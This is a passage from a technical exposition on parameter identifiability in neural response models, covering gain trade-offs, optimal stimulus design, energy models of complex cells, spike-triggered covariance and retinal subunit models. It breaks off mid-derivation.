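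Power laws are a realistic assumption for neurons. *Multiplicative Gain Changes Are Induced by Excitation or Inhibition Alone* (Murphy and Miller, 2003) models cortical cells with a power-law relation between voltage and firing rate, which arises from noise. But a real curve eventually levels off, and stimuli strong enough to reach that part can be used to determine the two weights separately. For example, $g(u)=u^2/(1+u^2)$ is close to $u^2$ for small $u$ and approaches 1 for large $u$. With $v$ measured in hundreds of spikes, the pair $w=1$, $v=4$ predicts 3.96 spikes at $x=0.1$, and the pair $w=2$, $v=1$ predicts 3.85. With Poisson noise, that difference would equal one standard error of the mean after about 300 repeats. At $x=2$, the predictions are 320 and 94 spikes, so a single presentation is enough to tell the pairs apart.

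DiMattina and Zhang found the same difference in simulations with a sigmoidal output curve and Poisson noise. The maximum likelihood estimates from different data sets scattered along the predicted curve $vw^{\alpha}=C$ when the stimuli lay between $-0.5$ and $0.5$, but clustered around the true weights when the stimuli lay between $-2$ and $2$. The wrong weights estimated from the narrower range also give the wrong function, since they mispredict responses to strong stimuli. Similarly, data from low contrasts alone can leave the constants of a normalization model confounded.

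If all the stimuli are weak, the fitting method determines the estimated weights, as it did for two parameters known only by their sum. A weak ridge penalty on $w^2+v^2$ selects the point on $vw^2=4$ closest to the origin, about $w=1.78$ and $v=1.26$, whichever pair generated the data. Gradient descent without a penalty ends near the same point if both weights start at small positive values, because small steps keep $w^2-2v^2$ nearly constant.

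### Which output curves allow a trade-off

Raising $v$ by 1% raises the response by 1% at every stimulus. Raising $w$ by 1% raises it by about $\varepsilon(u)$%, where $u=wx$ and

$$\varepsilon(u) = \frac{u\,g'(u)}{g(u)}$$

If $\varepsilon$ is the same at every stimulus, a change in $v$ can cancel any small change in $w$. $\varepsilon$ is constant over a whole range only if $g$ is a power law there, with exponent $\varepsilon$. For the curve $u^2/(1+u^2)$, $\varepsilon$ falls from 2 for very weak drive to 1.6 at $u=0.5$ and 0.4 at $u=2$. If $g$ is logarithmic, a bias on the network's output can cancel a change in $w$, because $v\ln(wx) = v\ln w + v\ln x$ and changing $w$ only adds a constant.

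For a rectified linear unit, the trade-off is exact for all stimuli. If $w$ and $a$ are positive,

$$v\max(0,\,wx) = \frac{v}{a}\max(0,\,a\,wx)$$

The pairs $w=1$, $v=4$ and $w=2$, $v=2$ therefore give identical responses to every stimulus, so no input-output experiment can distinguish them. The sign of $w$ is still identifiable, because a unit with a negative $w$ responds only to negative stimuli.

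Every rectified hidden unit in a larger network has the same freedom, because multiplying its incoming weights and bias by $a$ and dividing its outgoing weights by $a$ leaves the network's function unchanged. Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, count the independent ways a small change of parameters can alter the function. For networks with at least two inputs and at least two units in every hidden layer, they prove that the maximum count is the number of parameters minus the number of hidden units. A network with 400 inputs, five hidden units and one output has 2,011 parameters, so its maximum is 2,006. They also prove that some parameter settings have no ambiguity beyond reordering and rescaling the hidden units. Other settings have more ambiguity, even when the network needs all its units to compute the same function.

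A similar scaling occurs in recurrent networks, whose units feed back on one another. *The Coupling Strength Is a Scale Parameter in Threshold Power-Law Reservoirs* (2025) reports that, in networks of thresholded power-law units, the overall connection strength only sets a scale and doesn't affect training accuracy.

Setting $w=1$ by convention is harmless when the rescaling is exact, but not in the network with the saturating curve. If the true value were $w=2$, setting $w=1$ would double the stimulus strength at which the fitted response reaches half its maximum.

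### Inhibition that keeps a unit in a narrow range

Even a wide range of stimuli may drive a unit over only a small part of its output curve. DiMattina and Zhang simulated a centre-surround network, in which an excitatory output unit pools a narrow region of the stimulus and an inhibitory unit, which pools a broader region, suppresses it. The output unit's curve was a sigmoid, but under random stimuli the inhibition confined the unit to a range where the curve is nearly exponential. In that range $g(u)\approx Ae^{\alpha u}$, so if $s$ is the drive from the stimulus and $w_0$ is the bias,

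$$v\,g(s+w_0) \approx \big(v\,e^{\alpha w_0}\big)\,A\,e^{\alpha s}$$

The data determine only $ve^{\alpha w_0}$. An exponential LN model has the same ambiguity between gain and bias whatever the stimuli, because of its formula, but here the ambiguity arises from the stimuli used. With a logistic curve, for which $\alpha=1$, halving $v$ and raising $w_0$ by 0.69 reduces the response by less than 5% when $s+w_0$ is initially $-3$, by a third when it is initially 0, and by half at very strong drives.

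In the simulations, fits to different sets of random stimuli scattered along the predicted curve. Stimuli optimized for parameter estimation drove the output unit over its full range, and the fits then recovered the true weight and bias. The optimized stimuli had a complex correlated structure. For instance, a bright centre with a dark surround would excite the output unit without exciting the inhibitory unit much, and independent random pixels rarely form such a pattern.

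### Choosing stimuli to estimate the parameters

During the recording, the computer fits the model to the responses so far, searches for the stimulus whose response should be most informative about the parameters, presents that stimulus, and refits the model with the new response included.

A common measure of informativeness is the determinant of the Fisher information matrix. Suppose the experimenter presents two stimuli once each to the two-weight network with Poisson noise. With $\ln v$ and $\ln w$ as the parameters, the determinant is

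$$\det F = r_1 r_2\,(\varepsilon_1-\varepsilon_2)^2$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the expected spike counts. It is zero if $\varepsilon$ is the same at both stimuli, however strong the responses. For the curve $u^2/(1+u^2)$ with $w=1$, $v=4$ and stimuli between 0 and 2, the best pair is $x=2$ and $x=0.60$. If the largest permitted stimulus is 0.5, the best pair is 0.5 and 0.27, and the determinant is 256 times smaller. The area of the uncertainty region is inversely proportional to the determinant's square root, so the weaker pair needs 16 times as many presentations for the same joint precision.

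This calculation uses the true weights, which the experimenter does not know, so in practice the computer substitutes its current estimates. Errors in these estimates can reduce the determinant only modestly. If the current estimate were $w=2$, $v=1$ when the truth was $w=1$, $v=4$, the method would choose 2 and 0.34, which still gives two-thirds of the best determinant.

A second approximation is to represent the plausible parameter values by a Gaussian. DiMattina and Zhang took this from an algorithm for generalized linear models (LN models fitted by maximum likelihood), on which they built their method. A Gaussian's contours are ellipses, which fit a curved family such as $vw^2=4$ poorly. The tangent to that curve at $w=1$ reaches $v=0$ at $w=1.5$, where the curve has $v=1.78$.

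DiMattina and Zhang report that, on real data from auditory neurons of birds listening to song, the original algorithm's adaptively chosen stimuli gave accurate fits with far fewer samples. As of their 2013 review, however, nobody had run the algorithm during a live recording.

### Choosing stimuli to compare models

The best stimuli for estimating one model may do little to distinguish it from a rival. If two fitted models predict responses $f_1(\mathbf{x})$ and $f_2(\mathbf{x})$, the noise is Gaussian with variance $s^2$, and the first model is correct, then each presentation raises the log-likelihood of the first model relative to the second by an average of

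$$\frac{\big(f_1(\mathbf{x})-f_2(\mathbf{x})\big)^2}{2s^2}$$

The most useful stimulus therefore maximizes the squared difference between the predictions. With more than two candidate models, the experimenter can choose the stimulus expected to most reduce uncertainty about which one is right.

Suppose a neuron adds the outputs $a$ and $b$ of two subunits and squares the sum, so that its response is $(a+b)^2$. Another model multiplies a function of $a$ by a function of $b$ and predicts $(a+1)^2(b+1)^2/4$. The models agree whenever $a$ or $b$ equals 1, so varying one subunit while holding the other at 1 cannot distinguish them. At $a=b=2$ they predict 16 and 20.25, and at $a=b=3$ they predict 36 and 64. With a noise variance of 16, each presentation adds on average 0.56 to the log-likelihood ratio at $a=b=2$ and 24.5 at $a=b=3$.

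Brozović, Abbott and Andersen (2008), in *Mechanism of gain modulation at single neuron and network levels*, note that additive and multiplicative mechanisms can be hard to tell apart from extracellular recordings, especially if the cells have power-law response curves. They derive a mathematical constraint that distinguishes the mechanisms if there are enough data of the right type. With an exponential curve, the distinction can vanish, since $e^{a+b}=e^ae^b$.

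DiMattina and Zhang tested the two-stage approach on a simulated neuron that added the outputs of two subunits, each with a striped filter of 12 by 12 pixels. They fitted an additive and a multiplicative model, using stimuli optimized in turn for estimating each one. They then compared the models by the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which rewards a good fit and penalizes extra parameters. At the end of the estimation phase, the BIC favoured the correct, additive model only about half the time.

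After 500 further stimuli optimized to discriminate between the models, the BIC favoured the additive model in 24 of 25 runs. A 95% confidence interval for this success rate extends down to about 80%. Further stimuli optimized for estimation improved the choice only moderately, and random ones did not improve it at all. Experimenters have since used the procedure on single neurons in the primate inferior colliculus, an auditory area of the midbrain, to distinguish two models of how cells combine sound frequencies. The true circuit is unknown there, so the success rate cannot be measured as it was in the simulation.

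### A missing true model and an adapting neuron

One of the two candidates in the simulated test was the true model, but a real neuron may match neither. Suppose its mean response at $a=b=3$ is 55 spikes, while the additive model predicts 36 and the multiplicative model 64. Each presentation then favours the multiplicative model by 8.75 log units on average, and the BIC soon selects it with near certainty, although its prediction is 9 spikes too high. Comparing the selected model's predictions with the noise ceiling on the same stimuli would reveal the error.

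Adaptation can produce a precise but wrong estimate. Suppose the earlier network with the saturating curve starts with $w=1$ and $v=4$, but $v$ has fallen to 2 by the time the strong stimuli arrive. The early responses to weak stimuli imply $vw^2=4$, and the later responses at $x=2$ are half what they would have been without adaptation. A model with fixed weights of $w=1.5$ and $v=1.78$ fits both sets of responses, so the strong stimuli, which were meant to identify the network's weights, identify a pair it never had.

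Optimized sequences are especially prone to this problem because they can converge on very similar stimuli. DiMattina and Zhang suggest mixing in random stimuli, which lengthens the experiment, or including adaptation in the model. The algorithm for generalized linear models tolerated drifting parameters in simulations, and DiMattina and Zhang note that adaptation is weak in many neurons.

### Trade-offs that remain in recurrent networks

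Doruk and Zhang (2019), in *Adaptive Stimulus Design for Dynamic Recurrent Neural Network Models*, applied stimulus design to a simulated network with one excitatory and one inhibitory unit. They used only the excitatory unit's spikes to estimate eight parameters: two input weights, four connection weights, and the constants $\beta_e$ and $\beta_i$, which set how quickly the two units respond. Once activity settles under a steady stimulus, $\beta_e$ and $\beta_i$ drop out of the equations, so the settled activity cannot determine them. Doruk and Zhang therefore built each 3-second stimulus from a sum of five cosine waves and optimized the waves' amplitudes and phases.

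With 120 stimuli per run, the optimized stimuli gave smaller average errors than random ones for all eight parameters, and the difference was statistically significant for seven. Doruk and Zhang estimate from the likelihoods of the fits that optimization saves about a third of the stimuli, but these likelihoods are hard to compare because the two kinds of stimuli evoke different spike trains. The spread of the estimates is a more direct guide. If the spread shrinks with the square root of the number of stimuli, matching the optimized design would take about 1.2 times as many random stimuli for the excitatory unit's input weight and 3.6 times as many for $\beta_e$.

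Three pairs of parameters still had strongly correlated errors under the optimized stimuli. One pair is $\beta_e$ and the excitatory unit's input weight $w_e$, whose product sets how strongly the stimulus drives the unit. Raising $\beta_e$ by 25% and lowering $w_e$ by 20% leaves that product unchanged. The other two pairs both include the inhibitory connection onto the excitatory unit. It trades off with $\beta_i$ and with the excitatory unit's connection to itself, since extra self-excitation can offset extra inhibition near equilibrium. None of these trade-offs is exact, because each parameter also has effects that its partner cannot cancel.

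The search for stimuli also has local optima. A single run of the parameter fit had about an 85% chance of finding the best solution, but the search for the best stimulus amplitudes succeeded only 17.5% of the time in the worst case. A poor early estimate can also lead to stimuli that fail to correct it. A preliminary experiment on auditory cortex, which used a model without feedback, kept four independent sets of estimates throughout to reduce this risk. Computing time was also an obstacle for Doruk and Zhang, since each run took over 100 hours to simulate six minutes of stimulation.

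Experimenters can now also stimulate chosen neurons directly. *Active learning of neural population dynamics using two-photon holographic optogenetics* (2024) develops methods for choosing which groups of neurons to activate with light while a microscope records the effects on the rest of the population. In a circuit like the centre-surround network, such stimulation could drive the output unit into the part of its curve that inhibition prevents random sensory stimuli from reaching.

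## The energy model of a complex cell

The energy model reproduces a complex cell's tolerance to changes in an edge's position by adding the squared outputs of a quadrature pair of filters. With suitable stimuli, the cell's responses determine this sum of squares, but not the two filters or even how many filters there are.

### Rotating the filters

Let $K = [\mathbf{k}_1\;\mathbf{k}_2]$ be the matrix whose columns are the two filters. The energy is a quadratic form:

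$$(\mathbf{k}_1^{\top}\mathbf{x})^2+(\mathbf{k}_2^{\top}\mathbf{x})^2 = \mathbf{x}^{\top}KK^{\top}\mathbf{x} = \mathbf{x}^{\top}Q\,\mathbf{x}$$

Now replace $K$ by $KR$, where $R$ is a $2\times2$ rotation matrix, so that $RR^{\top}$ is the identity. The quadratic form does not change:

$$(KR)(KR)^{\top} = KRR^{\top}K^{\top} = KK^{\top} = Q$$

The rotated filters therefore give the same response as the original filters to every stimulus, whatever the final output curve $g$. For example, the filters $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ have outputs 3 and 4 for the two-pixel stimulus $\mathbf{x}=(3,4)$, so the energy is $9+16=25$. Rotating the filters by 45 degrees gives $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ and $(-1,1)/\sqrt2$, whose squared outputs, 24.5 and 0.5, also add up to 25.

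For a quadrature pair, a rotation shifts the stripes of both filters by the same fraction of a cycle, because $\cos\varphi\cos\omega s+\sin\varphi\sin\omega s=\cos(\omega s-\varphi)$. The responses do not determine whether one of the filters has a bright bar or an edge at its centre, but they do determine the plane that the two filters span, and the matrix $Q$ up to a scale factor that the output curve can compensate for.

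Rajan and Bialek found this ambiguity when they fitted two filters to a simulated complex cell's responses to 20,000 natural image patches. The fitted filters spanned the same plane as the true ones but matched them only after a rotation.

### How many filters, and which operation

Three filters can do the work of two. Take three directions 120 degrees apart and scale each unit filter by $\sqrt{2/3}$:

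$$\sqrt{\tfrac23}\,(1,0),\qquad \sqrt{\tfrac23}\,\big(-\tfrac12,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\big),\qquad \sqrt{\tfrac23}\,\big(-\tfrac12,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\big)$$

Their squared outputs for $\mathbf{x}=(3,4)$ are 6.00, 2.57 and 16.43, which again total 25. The totals agree for every other stimulus too, because the three matrices $\mathbf{k}_j\mathbf{k}_j^{\top}$ add up to the identity, as do the two matrices for the perpendicular pair.

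Rajan and Bialek's fits show the same redundancy. When they allowed three, four or five filters for the two-filter cell, the extra filters became combinations of the two true filters rather than shrinking to zero, and the fit captured no more information about the spikes. The rank of $Q$, its number of nonzero eigenvalues, was still 2. The rank is the smallest number of squared filters that could produce the response, but a real cell may have more.

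A squared filter is also equivalent to two half-squared filters of opposite sign:

$$u^2 = \lfloor u\rfloor^2+\lfloor -u\rfloor^2$$

One term on the right is always zero and the other equals $u^2$. A complex cell with two squaring subunits therefore has the same input-output function as one that adds four half-squaring subunits. Each half-squaring subunit resembles a simple cell, since it responds to a pattern but not to the pattern's negative.

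A model that multiplies its inputs can be equivalent to one that squares their sums and differences. In *Features and dimensions*, Bialek and de Ruyter van Steveninck describe the correlator model of motion vision in flies, which multiplies filtered signals from neighbouring photoreceptors and subtracts one product from another, giving $s_1s_4-s_2s_3$. Each product is a difference of squares, $s_1s_4=\tfrac14(s_1+s_4)^2-\tfrac14(s_1-s_4)^2$, so four squaring subunits, two excitatory and two suppressive, would give exactly the same output as the multiplying circuit.

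### Experiments that could separate these mechanisms

The rotation ambiguity depends on exact squaring. If each subunit instead saturates, with output $u^2/(1+u^2)$, its response to weak stimuli is still close to $u^2$, so the perpendicular pair and its 45-degree rotation are almost indistinguishable. But at $\mathbf{x}=(3,4)$ their summed outputs are 1.84 and 1.29. Strong stimuli could therefore identify the filters, as they separated the weights in the two-weight network, provided the experimenter knows the form of the saturation.

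If the subunits square their filter outputs, silencing one would help distinguish the circuits. When intact, all four circuits with two-pixel filters respond to both stimuli with an energy of 25. The table gives the energy that remains after an experimenter silences one subunit in each circuit.

| Circuit | Silenced subunit | Energy at $(3,4)$ | Energy at $(-3,4)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two perpendicular squared filters | $(1,0)$ | 16 | 16 |
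| The same pair rotated by 45 degrees | $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ | 0.5 | 24.5 |
| Three squared filters, 120 degrees apart | $\sqrt{2/3}\,(1,0)$ | 19 | 19 |
| Four half-squared filters | the one for positive $x_1$ | 16 | 25 |

In a real cortex, silencing one cell can also change the activity of others, so the comparison would be less clean.

The choice of stimuli can also introduce ambiguity. Experimenters often scale all images to the same contrast, which gives every stimulus vector the same length. With three pixels and length 5, $x_1^2+x_2^2 = 25-x_3^2$, so a cell excited by the first two pixels responds exactly like a cell with a steady drive of 25 that is suppressed by the third. With 400 pixels, two excitatory filters are equivalent to 398 suppressive ones plus a steady drive. Varying the contrast distinguishes the two models. At $(3,0,4)$ both predict an energy of 9, but at $(6,0,8)$ the excitatory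 model predicts 36 and the suppressive model predicts $-39$.

### Spike-triggered covariance

Because an energy cell fires equally to a stimulus and its negative, its spike-triggered average is zero, but the stimuli that precede spikes still have a different variance. A cell with filter $\mathbf{k}$ fires when $\mathbf{k}^{\top}\mathbf{x}$ is either strongly positive or strongly negative, so the stimuli that precede spikes vary more along $\mathbf{k}$ than the stimuli in general do. *Spike-triggered covariance* measures this by comparing two covariance matrices:

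$$\Delta C = \mathrm{Cov}[\mathbf{x}\mid\text{spike}]-\mathrm{Cov}[\mathbf{x}]$$

With Gaussian white noise of variance 1 and a firing rate proportional to the energy, the result is particularly simple:

$$\Delta C = \frac{E[\mathbf{x}\mathbf{x}^{\top}\,\mathbf{x}^{\top}Q\,\mathbf{x}]}{E[\mathbf{x}^{\top}Q\,\mathbf{x}]}-I = \frac{2Q+\mathrm{tr}(Q)\,I}{\mathrm{tr}(Q)}-I = \frac{2Q}{\mathrm{tr}(Q)}$$

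Here $\mathrm{tr}(Q)$ is the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries. The method therefore recovers $Q$ up to scale. If the two filters are perpendicular and have unit length, the variance of the spike-triggered stimuli is 2 along any direction in their plane and 1 along any direction perpendicular to that plane. With a different output curve, the eigenvectors of $\Delta C$ are still those of $Q$, but the eigenvalues change.

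In Dehghani's simulation, the leading eigenvector of $\Delta C$ had a correlation of 0.989 with the true filter, compared with 0.061 for the average. That cell had one squared filter, so there was only one direction to find. With two filters of equal strength, the method can recover their plane perfectly but return a pair of eigenvectors rotated by 45 degrees within it, so that each has a correlation of only 0.71 with its matching filter. Noise alone determines this rotation, so two halves of one recording can give different filters. An analyst should therefore compare the planes rather than the individual filters.

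The eigenvectors are a mathematical convention and need not correspond to the cell's inputs. They are always perpendicular, but inputs need not be. Suppose the true filters are $(1,0)$ and $(0.6,0.8)$. Then

$$Q=\begin{pmatrix}1.36&0.48\\0.48&0.64\end{pmatrix}$$

and the eigenvectors, scaled to reproduce $Q$, are $(1.13,0.57)$ and $(0.28,-0.57)$. Neither is a true filter, although both pairs give an energy of 34 for $\mathbf{x}=(3,4)$.

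The mismatch between the number of eigenvectors and the number of filters is larger in an auditory example from Rajan and Bialek. Their model neuron passes sound through one filter, squares the output, and averages the result over a short time. If the averaging window is much shorter than the filter, $\Delta C$ has two leading eigenvectors, which form a quadrature pair. If the window is longer than the filter, $\Delta C$ has many, which look like time-shifted copies of the filter. In both cases, counting eigenvectors would overestimate the number of filters.

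Spike-triggered covariance also relies on Gaussian stimuli. Natural images differ in contrast, and an energy cell fires mostly in response to the high-contrast ones. Suppose the stimuli are white noise, half with variance 0.2 and half with variance 1.8, so the average variance is still 1. The variance of the spike-triggered stimuli is then 3.28 in the plane of the filters and 1.64 in every other direction. For a 400-pixel stimulus, all 400 eigenvalues of $\Delta C$ are therefore positive, although only two directions affect the cell. Natural images also have correlations beyond contrast, which can turn the leading eigenvectors away from the true plane.

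### How many spikes the plane needs

The energy model is what statisticians call a *multi-index model*, in which the response depends on a few projections of the stimulus, $r=G(\mathbf{v}_1^{\top}\mathbf{x},\ldots,\mathbf{v}_m^{\top}\mathbf{x})$. In the fly example, the recent stimulus consists of at least 100 numbers, but the simple correlator uses only four combinations of them.

For spike-triggered covariance with white noise, random-matrix theory gives the number of spikes at which the relevant directions begin to emerge. With $n$ spikes and $d$ pixels, both large, sampling noise alone spreads the measured variances from $(1-\sqrt{d/n})^2$ to $(1+\sqrt{d/n})^2$. A direction whose true variance is $1+\ell$ stands out from this noise only if

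$$n > \frac{d}{\ell^{2}}$$

For the energy cell above, $\ell=1$, so the threshold for a 400-pixel stimulus is 400 spikes. With 400 spikes, noise spreads the variances from 0 to 4 and hides the true value of 2. With 4,000 spikes, the noise variances reach only 1.73, while the two relevant directions give variances of about 2.2. About 82% of each leading eigenvector's squared length then lies in the true plane, and this share rises to 98% with 40,000 spikes. If half of the spikes were spontaneous, $\ell$ would fall to 0.5 and the threshold would rise to 1,600 spikes.

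This linear growth with $d$ holds only if the stimuli that trigger spikes differ in mean or variance from the full set of stimuli. If a cell fires when the product of three perpendicular projections is positive, its spike-triggered average and $\Delta C$ are both zero, so neither method finds the three directions, however long the recording. An analyst would need third-order statistics, of which a 400-pixel stimulus has about 10.7 million.

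Finding the directions is also easier than finding the function $G$. A table of $G$ with ten bins per projection has 100 entries for two projections and 100,000 for five. Rajan, Marre and Tkačik (2012), in *Learning quadratic receptive fields from neural responses to natural stimuli*, put the practical limit at about three filters for estimating both the filters and the output function, although experimenters have estimated as many as 14 filters without the output function. Assuming an energy model avoids this problem because the response then depends on a single number, $\mathbf{x}^{\top}Q\,\mathbf{x}$.

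### Fitting the filters directly

For 400 pixels, a $Q$ of rank 2 has 799 free parameters (the weights of two filters, minus one for the rotation), compared with 80,200 for a general $Q$. If the output curve is unknown, the scale of $Q$ is arbitrary and each count falls by one. Fitting the two filters directly by gradient descent therefore involves far fewer parameters than fitting a general $Q$, but it makes the loss nonconvex.

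With one filter, the task is to find $\mathbf{k}$ from values of $(\mathbf{k}^{\top}\mathbf{x})^2$, where the sign of each output has been lost. Mathematicians call this *phase retrieval*, and the landscape can be surprisingly benign. If the response is the energy plus noise and the stimuli are Gaussian white noise, the expected squared error of fitted filters $\hat K$ is, apart from a constant,

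$$L(\hat K) = 2\,\lVert \hat K\hat K^{\top}-Q\rVert^2 + \big(\mathrm{tr}(\hat K\hat K^{\top}-Q)\big)^2$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. For one or two filters, and with the right number of them in the fit, every minimum of this function is global. The gradient can vanish at wrong answers, but each of them has a way down. If a fitted filter points outside the true plane, rotating it towards a missing direction lowers the loss. If a fitted filter is zero, letting it grow along a missing direction does the same.

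This calculation assumes unlimited data. For one filter and independent Gaussian stimuli, phase-retrieval theorems show that the same conclusion holds with high probability once the number of samples exceeds a constant multiple of $d$ times a power of $\log d$. The theorems do not extend to arbitrary stimuli.

A two-pixel example shows how other stimuli can create a bad minimum. Let the true filter be $(1,1)$, and let the experimenter show only the stimuli $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$. The noiseless responses are 1, 1 and 4, which determine the filter up to its sign. If $(1,1)$ appears one-tenth as often as each of the others, the loss for a fitted filter $(a,b)$ is

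$$(a^2-1)^2+(b^2-1)^2+0.1\,\big((a+b)^2-4\big)^2$$

This has a local minimum at $(1,-1)$, where the loss is 1.6 and the model predicts no response to $(1,1)$, the stimulus that drives the cell most. The point is a local minimum whenever $(1,1)$ appears less than a quarter as often as each of the other two stimuli, and becomes a saddle point if $(1,1)$ appears more often than that.

### Fitting the quadratic form

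Fitting $Q$ first and extracting the filters afterwards avoids this trap, because the energy is linear in the entries of $Q$. In the same example, the three responses give $Q_{11}=1$, $Q_{22}=1$ and $Q_{11}+Q_{22}+2Q_{12}=4$, so $Q_{12}=1$ however rarely the third stimulus appears.

The disadvantage is that $Q$ has many entries, so estimating it takes a lot of data. A low-rank penalty reduces the amount needed by favouring matrices with few nonzero eigenvalues. Penalizing the rank itself makes the problem intractable, so analysts usually penalize the trace, which is the sum of the eigenvalues, and require that $Q$ have no negative eigenvalues. The trace penalty keeps the problem convex and tends to push small eigenvalues to exactly zero.

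Lazar, Ukani and Zhou (2018), in *Sparse Functional Identification of Complex Cells from Spike Times*, tested this approach on a simulated complex cell with 41-dimensional stimuli. The cell accumulated its energy, plus a constant bias, until it reached a threshold and fired. The time between two spikes therefore determined the total energy over that interval, giving one exact linear equation for $Q$. Solving for a general $Q$ would take at least 861 equations. They ran the trace method on sets of only 60 to 160 spikes and reported very accurate recovery once there were enough spikes. In a circuit of 19 such cells, the fitted models allowed perfect reconstruction of new stimuli after more than 19 one-second trials, or roughly 140 spikes per cell.

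These cells had no noise, and Lazar and colleagues knew the constants of the spike generator. A real neuron's interspike intervals vary from trial to trial, so each interval would give only an approximate equation, and identifying the model would require more spikes.

Lazar and colleagues also cite a theorem that on the order of $d\log d$ measurements are enough, or about 2,400 for 400 pixels, ignoring the constant. The theorem requires the measurements to approximately preserve the size of every low-rank matrix, and responses to single images do not. The matrix $\mathbf{x}_1\mathbf{x}_1^{\top}/\lVert\mathbf{x}_1\rVert^2$, built from one of the images shown, is a counterexample. Its mean squared response over all Gaussian images is 3, but its response to $\mathbf{x}_1$ itself is about 400. Squared, that one response adds about 67 to the average over 2,400 images. The theorems on Gaussian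 phase retrieval are the relevant guarantee for such data.

The convex fit needs a lot of memory when the stimuli have many dimensions. Lazar and colleagues therefore give a nonconvex alternative. They write $Q$ as a product of two thin matrices and solve for each in turn while holding the other fixed, starting from an estimate much like spike-triggered covariance.

When spikes are random, maximum likelihood can replace the exact equations. Rajan and colleagues describe fits of this kind with a fixed output curve, such as the exponential, whose argument includes $\mathbf{x}^{\top}Q\,\mathbf{x}$. For suitable curves, the problem is convex in $Q$ but not in the filters. If the assumed curve is wrong, the estimate of $Q$ can be biased, as can the estimate of a single filter.

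In one simulation, Rajan and colleagues built a neuron from perpendicular filters, and the convex fit recovered a quadrature pair as the eigenvectors of $Q$. This confirms that the method finds $Q$, but the test would not have revealed a failure to find filters that overlap.

### Maximally informative stimulus energy

Rajan and Bialek's method extends maximally informative dimensions from a direction to a quadratic form. The two histograms show the energy $\mathbf{x}^{\top}Q\,\mathbf{x}$ instead of a projection, and the analyst searches for the $Q$ that maximizes the information. Like the original, the method needs neither Gaussian stimuli nor an assumed output curve.

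Fitting $Q$ again requires a nonconvex search. Rajan and Bialek deal with local maxima by starting with large steps and gradually shrinking them, which often helps but is not guaranteed to work. In a test with ten-dimensional stimuli and about 1,000 spikes, the search reached the true matrix after 40 steps from a random start and after 30 from the spike-triggered covariance matrix. Partway through, the information was already close to its maximum, but the matrix still looked completely different from the true one, so stopping there would have given good predictions with the wrong $Q$.

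The amount of data needed to estimate $Q$ depends on what the analyst assumes about it. In Rajan and Bialek's tests with unrestricted matrices, the error curves for stimuli of 10 to 50 dimensions coincided when plotted against the number of spikes per free entry. The curves started at one spike per entry, where the error was largest. Even at that ratio, a 400-pixel stimulus would need 80,200 spikes, or about 4.5 hours of recording at five spikes a second. Structure in $Q$ can make estimation easier. For the auditory model neuron, about 50,000 spikes from 42 minutes of birdsong were enough to recover a $300\times300$ matrix, which has 45,150 free entries, with an error below 5% of that between unrelated random matrices.

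One can also build $Q$ from smooth bumps. Rajan and colleagues recovered a $500\times500$ matrix to within about 1% from 400 bumps, but this approach would lose any detail finer than the bumps. They also suggest starting the information search from a convex fit, so that it begins near a good answer and can correct errors caused by the assumed output curve.

### What a penalty can choose

A ridge penalty on the filters cannot remove the rotation ambiguity, because the sum of their squared weights is the trace of $Q$, which is the same for every rotation. The ridge penalty is therefore also a low-rank penalty on $Q$. A smoothness penalty on squared differences between neighbouring weights also depends only on $Q$, as does a locality penalty that multiplies each squared weight by its squared distance from one common centre. All three penalties can change which $Q$ the fit selects, but each has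 the same value for every filter pair that produces that $Q$.

Requiring the filters to be perpendicular selects the eigenvectors if the eigenvalues differ. If the eigenvalues are equal, every perpendicular pair of equal length in the plane satisfies the requirement.

A sparsity penalty on the sum of absolute weights distinguishes between rotations of a filter pair. The sum is 2 for the pair $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ and 2.83 for its 45-degree rotation, so the penalty selects the first pair whichever one the cell has. The penalty can also reject a true pair that looks sparse. The overlapping filters $(1,0)$ and $(0.6,0.8)$ have a sum of 2.4, but the pair $(1.17,0.41)$ and $(0,0.69)$ produces the same $Q$ with a sum of 2.26. The true pair is only a local minimum of the penalty among the rotations, so an analyst who restarted the fit and kept the best score would discard it.

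A locality penalty that gives each filter its own centre is lower when the filters cover separate small patches, and researchers apply similar penalties to the rectified subunits of retinal ganglion cells. The penalty barely changes when a quadrature pair is rotated, because both filters still cover the same patch. To choose among those rotations, an experimenter would have to record from the cell's inputs or silence them.

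## Subunit models of retinal ganglion cells

Each bipolar cell pools signals from one or more photoreceptors. Its synapses onto ganglion cells rectify, passing on increases in the bipolar cell's activity but little of any decrease. So if one bipolar cell becomes more active and its neighbour becomes less active by the same amount, the changes don't cancel, and the ganglion cell can still fire. A two-stage cascade models this with rectifying subunits.

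Freeman, Field and colleagues (2015), in *Mapping nonlinear receptive field structure in primate retina at single cone resolution*, showed this directly in macaque retina. They darkened one cone (a photoreceptor used in daylight) while brightening another that fed the same ganglion cell. An LN cell that weights the two cones equally would barely respond. But in 73 of 78 pairs, the response was at least half as large as when they darkened one cone alone.

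### How rectification limits rotation

Rectification removes most of the freedom to rotate filters that squaring allows in the energy model. Suppose a cell has two half-squaring subunits with filters $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, so that its response is $\lfloor x_1\rfloor^2+\lfloor x_2\rfloor^2$. Rotating both filters 45 degrees counterclockwise leaves the response to the stimulus $(3,4)$ at 25, but changes the response to $(3,-4)$ from 9 to 0. The original cell is silent only when neither pixel is positive, and this silent region rotates with the filters, so the two filter pairs can be distinguished by their responses.

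The freedom returns if the cell also has subunits for the opposite patterns, because each opposite pair then sums to a full square. This matters less in the retina than in the cortex, since many ganglion cells respond mainly to brightening (ON cells) or mainly to darkening (OFF cells).

### Splitting and merging

Two exact ambiguities remain. Subunits with the same nonlinearity can swap places, and one subunit can split into copies of itself:

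$$w\,h(\mathbf{k}^{\top}\mathbf{x}) = \alpha w\,h(\mathbf{k}^{\top}\mathbf{x}) + (1-\alpha)w\,h(\mathbf{k}^{\top}\mathbf{x})$$

Every $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 gives the same response, so a model with one subunit too many has a continuous line of equally good solutions. The extra subunit can also have weight zero, in which case its filter can be anything.

Overlapping subunits come close to a third ambiguity. Suppose two subunits have the filters $\mathbf{k}+\boldsymbol{\delta}$ and $\mathbf{k}-\boldsymbol{\delta}$ and the same smooth nonlinearity. If $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ is small,

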